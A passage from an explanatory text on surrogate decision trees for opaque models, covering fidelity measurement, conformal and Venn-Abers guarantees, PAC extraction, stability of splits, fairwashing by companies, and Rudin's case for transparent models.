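Fidelity drops only when applicants' incomes don't fit the usual pattern for their postcodes. If well-paid people move south and make up 4% of next year's applicants, the model will grant them loans and the tree will refuse them. Fidelity will then fall to 96%, which most people would still call high.

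Different queries would have revealed the problem, but more test cases from the same town would not. Suppose half the applicants live in the north, and a program generates queries by drawing income and postcode independently. Half of the queries describe people who don't exist in this town, such as well-paid southerners. Income still separates the model's answers perfectly, but each side of the river now has an even mix of grants and refusals, so the learner uses income.

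Unrealistic inputs like these made small trees worse in the PRELIM experiments. Realistic queries are better for copying the model's answers on real cases, but breaking up correlations makes it easier to find out which features the model responds to. One way to get both benefits is to extract the tree from realistic inputs, then change only the postcode of real applicants and query the model again. If no answer changes, the model does not use postcode for these applicants.

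The tree also depends on the algorithm that learns it. Mairhöfer and colleagues note that CART tends to favour variables with many possible split points, because these give it more chances to find a split that looks good. When two features are nearly tied, the choice between them may therefore reflect CART's bias more than the model. GUIDE and CTree reduce this bias by first choosing the variable with a statistical test and then looking for the split point.

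The third premise holds if the two models agree on every possible input, including combinations of values that never occur, as with the exact trees of Vidal and colleagues. Changing an applicant's postcode then changes the tree's prediction exactly when it changes the forest's. The two may still compute the prediction differently, which matters to an engineer who wants to repair the model but not to an applicant who asks what would have changed the decision. A copy that disagrees with the forest on some inputs can match its predictions well but reflect its use of variables poorly, as the comparison of twelve methods showed.

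### Uneven fidelity

A tree with 90% fidelity might have ten leaves of equal size, nine with 95% fidelity and one with 45%. In the last leaf, the tree disagrees with the model more often than it agrees. Johansson and colleagues call a low-fidelity copy misleading at worst, and point out that a single figure for the whole test set doesn't show whether the two models will agree on a particular case.

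Estimates of fidelity taken from the training inputs in each leaf are too high, because the learner selects tests that make the leaves look uniform on those inputs. For example, if the opaque model's answer was "grant" for 19 of the 20 training inputs in a leaf, 95% would be too high an estimate of the fidelity there. In a tutorial on *conformal prediction*, Linusson and Johansson (2014) raise the same worry about ordinary predictions, asking how good a program's estimate is when it gives an 80% chance that a drug candidate is non-toxic.

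Whether a small decision tree can be faithful everywhere depends on the model. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (2024) makes this its central question and defines a model's interpretability by how well simple decision trees can approximate it. If no small tree is faithful everywhere, the next best thing is to know where the tree fails.

### Guaranteed fidelity through conformal prediction

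One remedy is conformal prediction, which produces a set of possible answers and limits how often that set misses the right one. *CONFEX* (2025) notes that the method assumes nothing about the model and only exchangeability of the data.

*Rule Extraction with Guaranteed Fidelity* (Johansson, König and colleagues, 2014) applies conformal prediction to extracted models. The limit can apply to errors, as usual, or to infidelity, in which case the opaque model's answer counts as the right one. For infidelity, the opaque model labels calibration cases that were not used to train the tree. A case's score can be 1 minus the share of training cases in its leaf that have the same label. With a limit of 10% and 99 calibration cases, the threshold is again the 90th lowest score, and each leaf returns every answer that scores no higher than this.

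Suppose the threshold is 0.65. A leaf with 80% grants and 20% refusals has scores of 0.2 for grant and 0.8 for refuse, so it returns {grant}. A leaf with 60% grants has scores of 0.4 and 0.6, so it returns {grant, refuse}. The tree stays readable because all cases in a leaf get the same set. The calibration cases are easy to collect because they don't need true answers.

The 2014 paper tested three setups on 27 public data sets. In all three, the limits held and the answer sets were fairly small. A later paper from the same group, *Rule extraction with guarantees from regression models* (2022), extended the idea to numerical predictions, where the usual output is an interval. For example, if the tree and the model differ by at most 12 bike rentals in 90 of 99 calibration cases, the interval can be the tree's prediction plus or minus 12.

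The guarantee covers all the sets together, including those that contain both answers and so can never miss. Single answers can therefore agree with the model less often than the guarantee suggests. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants get a single answer, 400 get both, and the sets miss the model's answer for 100 applicants, the most that the limit allows on average. All 100 misses are then among the 600 single answers, so those agree with the model only 83% of the time. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so it can hold even if the misses fall mostly on one group of applicants.

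### A fidelity interval for every leaf

In 2022, Johansson and colleagues proposed a tree that states how faithful each of its leaves is likely to be. It uses a Venn-Abers predictor, a method that turns a model's score into a pair of probabilities:

1. Divide the training data. Two thirds are for the network and the tree, and one third is for calibration.
2. Train the network, and fit the tree to its answers in the usual way.
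3. Have the network label the calibration cases, and note the tree's score for each, which is the share of "grant" in its leaf.
4. For a new applicant, pretend that the network's answer is "refuse" and add the applicant to the calibration cases. Fit a curve that gives the frequency of "grant" for each score and never falls as the score rises. This technique is called isotonic regression. Read off the applicant's value, $p_0$.
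5. Repeat step 4 with "grant" as the pretended answer to get $p_1$.

The interval from $p_0$ to $p_1$ estimates the probability that the network would grant the loan. In a leaf that predicts "grant", this probability is the leaf's fidelity.

Take a leaf with 18 calibration cases, of which the network granted 17. If isotonic regression doesn't merge this leaf with its neighbours, $p_0$ is 17/19 and $p_1$ is 18/19, so the interval runs from 89.5% to 94.7%. A leaf with three calibration cases, all granted, has an interval from 75% to 100%. The uncalibrated tree might give a fidelity of 100% in both leaves. For a single figure, the paper uses

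$$p = \frac{p_1}{1 - p_0 + p_1},$$

which gives 90% for the first leaf and 80% for the second.

The main test used 25 two-class data sets. Before calibration, the trees overestimated their fidelity by 6 percentage points on average. These are four of the data sets and the overall average:

| Data set | Fidelity of the calibrated tree | Overestimate before calibration | Overestimate after calibration | Average interval |
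|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 73.3% | 19.3 points | 1.0 | 72.6–78.3% |
| Liver | 79.3% | 12.7 points | 0.5 | 78.5–82.9% |
| Diabetes | 87.4% | 6.3 points | 0.2 | 87.0–89.3% |
| Haberman | 98.3% | 0.8 points | −1.2 | 96.8–99.0% |
| Average of all 25 | 88.2% | 6.0 points | −0.7 | 86.5–90.5% |

The measured fidelity lay within the average interval on every data set. The typical calibration error, in which overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out, fell from 6.4 to 1.8 points. The paper says the error fell on all but two data sets, but its printed figures show three exceptions, all with high fidelity to begin with.

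Johansson and colleagues also report large gains in log loss and Brier loss, but the figures for the uncalibrated trees can't be right. The Brier loss is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the network's answer (0 or 1). For haberman, they report a Brier loss of 0.951 at a fidelity of 98.1%. Whenever the tree and the network agree, the squared difference is at most 0.25, so the average could not exceed about 0.26.

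Calibration does not change fidelity. On the sonar data, the tree still disagrees with the network on more than a quarter of the inputs, but the user now knows this. Holding back a third of the data for calibration lowered the networks' average accuracy only from 80.6% to 79.9%, and the trees' accuracy and fidelity hardly changed. However, the calibrated tree describes a network trained on two thirds of the data. Someone with a finished network could avoid this by calibrating on new cases.

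#### Three rules about molecules

The worked example was the network that predicts which molecules inhibit an enzyme. Its accuracy of 76.4% and the tree's 71.8% are compatible with any overall fidelity between 48% and 95%. The leaves are more informative:

| Conditions | Network's likely answer | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| LogP at most 1.2 | No inhibition | 96.1–100% |
| LogP above 4.1, at most 34% of carbon atoms with four single bonds, at most 6 aromatic rings, at most 3 rings, at least 5 rotatable bonds | Inhibition | 92.9–99.5% |
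| LogP above 2.5, between 47% and 56% of carbon atoms with four single bonds | Undecided | 45.1–65.6% |

The second rule has a redundant condition, since a molecule with at most three rings can't have more than six aromatic rings. The tree gives no explanation for molecules that fit the third rule. According to Johansson and colleagues, this implies only that there is no simple description of what the network does there, not that the network fails.

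An interval around 95% means that the two models agree on about 95% of the cases with that estimate. The other 5% might all be molecules of one particular kind, so the paper goes too far in saying that a user would always know exactly how well the tree approximates the model "for every instance". The intervals also don't show whether the network is right. The paper acknowledges that the network could be wrong about every molecule with a low LogP and the first rule would still have the same interval.

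Neither conformal sets nor Venn-Abers intervals would help with the lender's tree. The postcode leaf would have an interval close to 100%, because the calibration cases come from the same town.

### A guarantee from learning theory

*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* tries to guarantee fidelity by choosing the number of queries in advance. Let $|H|$ be the number of trees the learner could return and k the number of training queries on which the tree may disagree with the model. The tree then has a fidelity of at least $1-\epsilon$, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, if the number of queries m satisfies

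$$m \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{|H|\,(k+1)}{\delta\,\epsilon^{k}}\right) + k$$

By the paper's calculation, guaranteeing a fidelity of only 80% with 90% probability takes 132 queries for a tree with three tests and no disagreements, and 479 for a tree with 18 tests and up to 15 disagreements.

In the case study, four BERT-type language models filled in the first word of sentences such as "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer". The most common rule in the extracted trees assigned "she" to nurses, and other rules assigned "he" to industrialists, footballers and boxers. These rules agree with earlier findings of gender bias in the same models.

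The theorem assumes that some tree in the permitted class matches the model perfectly, which is doubtful for a language model and a tree with three tests. The case study also hardly needed the theorem, because its five birth periods, nine places and eight occupations make only 360 sentences, and anyone could query the model on all of them and calculate the fidelity exactly. When there are too many inputs to list, an ordinary test on fresh inputs gives a similar guarantee without assuming that a perfect tree exists. If a finished tree agrees with the model on 950 of 1,000 fresh inputs, its fidelity is almost certainly above 93%. Both guarantees hold only for the distribution the inputs came from.

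### Getting the same tree twice

Premise 4 fails if a second run with new query inputs produces a different tree. A tree learner chooses the best test at each node and never revisits that choice, so a different test at the top changes everything below it. Because querying the model takes little compute, Zhou and Hooker (2016) were able to make the choice repeatable in *Interpreting Models via Single Tree Approximation*. They built on an earlier project that turned an 82-question survey for diagnosing depression into a tree that uses seven questions on average. A doctor using such a tree would not want the questions to depend on the random numbers in one run.

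Their learner compares tests by the Gini index. For a group of inputs, the index is $1 - \sum_j p_j^2$, where $p_j$ is the share of answer j. It is 0 if all answers are the same, and the best test has the lowest average over the groups it creates. Let $\hat\Delta$ be the difference in this average between the best test and a rival, measured on n queries. In a fresh set of n queries, the difference will be approximately

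$$\hat\Delta^{*} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\hat\Delta,\ \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2/n$ is the variance of the measured difference. The 2 is there because both sets of queries are random. At each node, the procedure is:

1. Generate some inputs that reach the node, and have the opaque model label them with probabilities.
2. Find the best test. For each rival, calculate the probability p that it would win on a fresh set of queries.
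3. Add up these probabilities. The sum is an upper limit on the chance of choosing a different test next time.
4. If the sum is above the accepted risk α, generate more inputs and go back to step 2.

The number of queries for the next round follows from the formula. Writing $z_p$ for the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p, it is

$$n' = n\left(\frac{z_\alpha}{z_p}\right)^2$$

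If a competing test has a 20% chance of coming out ahead after 1,000 queries and the accepted risk is 5%, the procedure needs about 3,800 queries. If the chance is 40%, it needs about 42,000. If two tests are exactly tied, no number of queries is enough. Zhou and Hooker therefore set a maximum and choose whichever test is ahead at that point. This makes the tree least repeatable at splits where the leading tests are nearly tied.

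In the lender's tree, income and postcode are tied when the queries are real applicants, and the procedure runs to its maximum without choosing between them. But Zhou and Hooker's generator adds noise to numerical features and occasionally changes a category. If it gave 2% of the applicants a postcode on the other side of the river, postcode would have a Gini index of 0.039, against 0 for income, and the procedure would choose income nearly every time.

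Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) found in *Approximation Trees* that the procedure can need very large numbers of queries when competing tests are about equally good. They suspect that many published trees therefore depend more on the particular query inputs than on the model. This matters less if the tree replaces the model, because the tree still explains its own predictions even if chance determined some of its tests. But if the tree is supposed to explain the model, somebody else should be able to reproduce it.

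The 2018 paper also covers how deep the tree should be. If the opaque model is a random forest, statistical theory gives an estimate of how much its predictions would vary with different training data. A leaf needs no further tests once the forest's predictions there differ by no more than this. In the experiments, forests usually contained more signal than trees of ordinary depth could represent.

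One can report how stable the choice of split is instead of forcing it to be stable. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) reports the probability of choosing each feature and the distribution of the threshold for a given feature. For example, a node might split on income in 92 of 100 runs, with thresholds between 29,000 and 31,000. In *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction*, Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2020) made stability a design goal of the rule learner SIRUS.

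All of this assumes the opaque model stays the same. If the lender retrains the model on next year's data, the new tree may look different even with unlimited queries. And even if repeated extractions from the same model produce the same tree, that tree can be wrong about which feature the model uses.

### What readers get from a copied tree

To test the fifth premise directly, researchers would show people new cases and ask them to predict the opaque model's answers, with and without the tree. Few researchers who extract trees have done this. They mostly count leaves or conditions, and in their user study, Bastani and colleagues compared different extracted models with each other. Fidelity also limits how well people can predict with the tree, because at 88% fidelity, even those who apply it flawlessly mispredict the model in 12% of cases.

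Experiments with inherently transparent models suggest some caution. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices using a linear model. Those who could see a model with few features predicted its output better, but they were no better at deciding when to follow it, and seeing the model's workings made people worse at noticing its large mistakes.

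### Fairwashing

A company could also choose a misleading copy on purpose. Aïvodji and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* that this is feasible. Their program searches through many rule lists that imitate an unfair model and scores each one on fairness as well as fidelity. On income and reoffending data, it found lists that matched the model closely but looked considerably fairer. A company could keep using the unfair model and publish one of these lists as an explanation of it.

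An invented example with 1,000 applicants shows how little fidelity this can cost:

| Group | Applicants | Model grants | Copy grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 540 (60%) | 540 (60%) |
| Minority | 100 | 20 (20%) | 60 (60%) |

If the copy differs from the model only in granting 40 more loans to the minority, its fidelity is 96% and the gap between the groups disappears. A copy that disagrees with the model on a fraction D of applicants can change the gap by up to D divided by the smaller group's share of applicants, here 0.04/0.10, or 40 percentage points. An auditor who measured fidelity separately for each group would find 100% for the majority and 60% for the minority, but would need access to the model, or at least to its decisions, to do so.

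A copy can give the same answers as the original model and still mislead, by using a harmless feature in place of a forbidden one. In *"How do I fool you?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then produced rules that matched it closely but mentioned neither. Participants who knew the field were much more willing to trust the model after seeing these rules than after seeing rules that showed it used race and gender.

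### Rudin's case for transparent models

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a transparent model should make the predictions in the first place for decisions about bail or credit. She reasons that a copy that agreed with an opaque model everywhere would make that model unnecessary, while any other copy is wrong somewhere. If the copy is wrong for one case in ten, a person can't tell whether to believe its explanation for a given case.

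Rudin calls it a myth that this reduces accuracy on data with meaningful features, where different kinds of models often do about equally well. Her example is a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences that predicts reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. She also argues that when many different models fit the data about equally well, one of them is likely to be readable.

The evidence from extraction is mixed on this. Hu and colleagues' surrogate for home loans lost no accuracy on new loans, while Johansson and colleagues' trees were on average slightly less accurate than their networks. But Johansson and colleagues used standard settings and did not look for the best possible transparent model.

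Fidelity intervals answer part of her first argument, because they show which leaves of the copy are unreliable. They don't solve the lender's problem, so a person could still get the wrong reason for a decision, even in a leaf with a near-perfect interval.

Her argument does not apply to oracle coaching or G-REX, where the opaque model only helps to build the tree and the tree makes the decisions. PRELIM's results support using an opaque model this way, since trees trained with its help were, on average, slightly more accurate than trees of similar size learned directly from the data.

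Rudin's advice is hardest to follow when the model belongs to somebody else. Tan and colleagues could not replace COMPAS with a rule list, and neither can a defendant who wants to challenge a score. They can only study a copy and, where they can query the original, check their findings against it.
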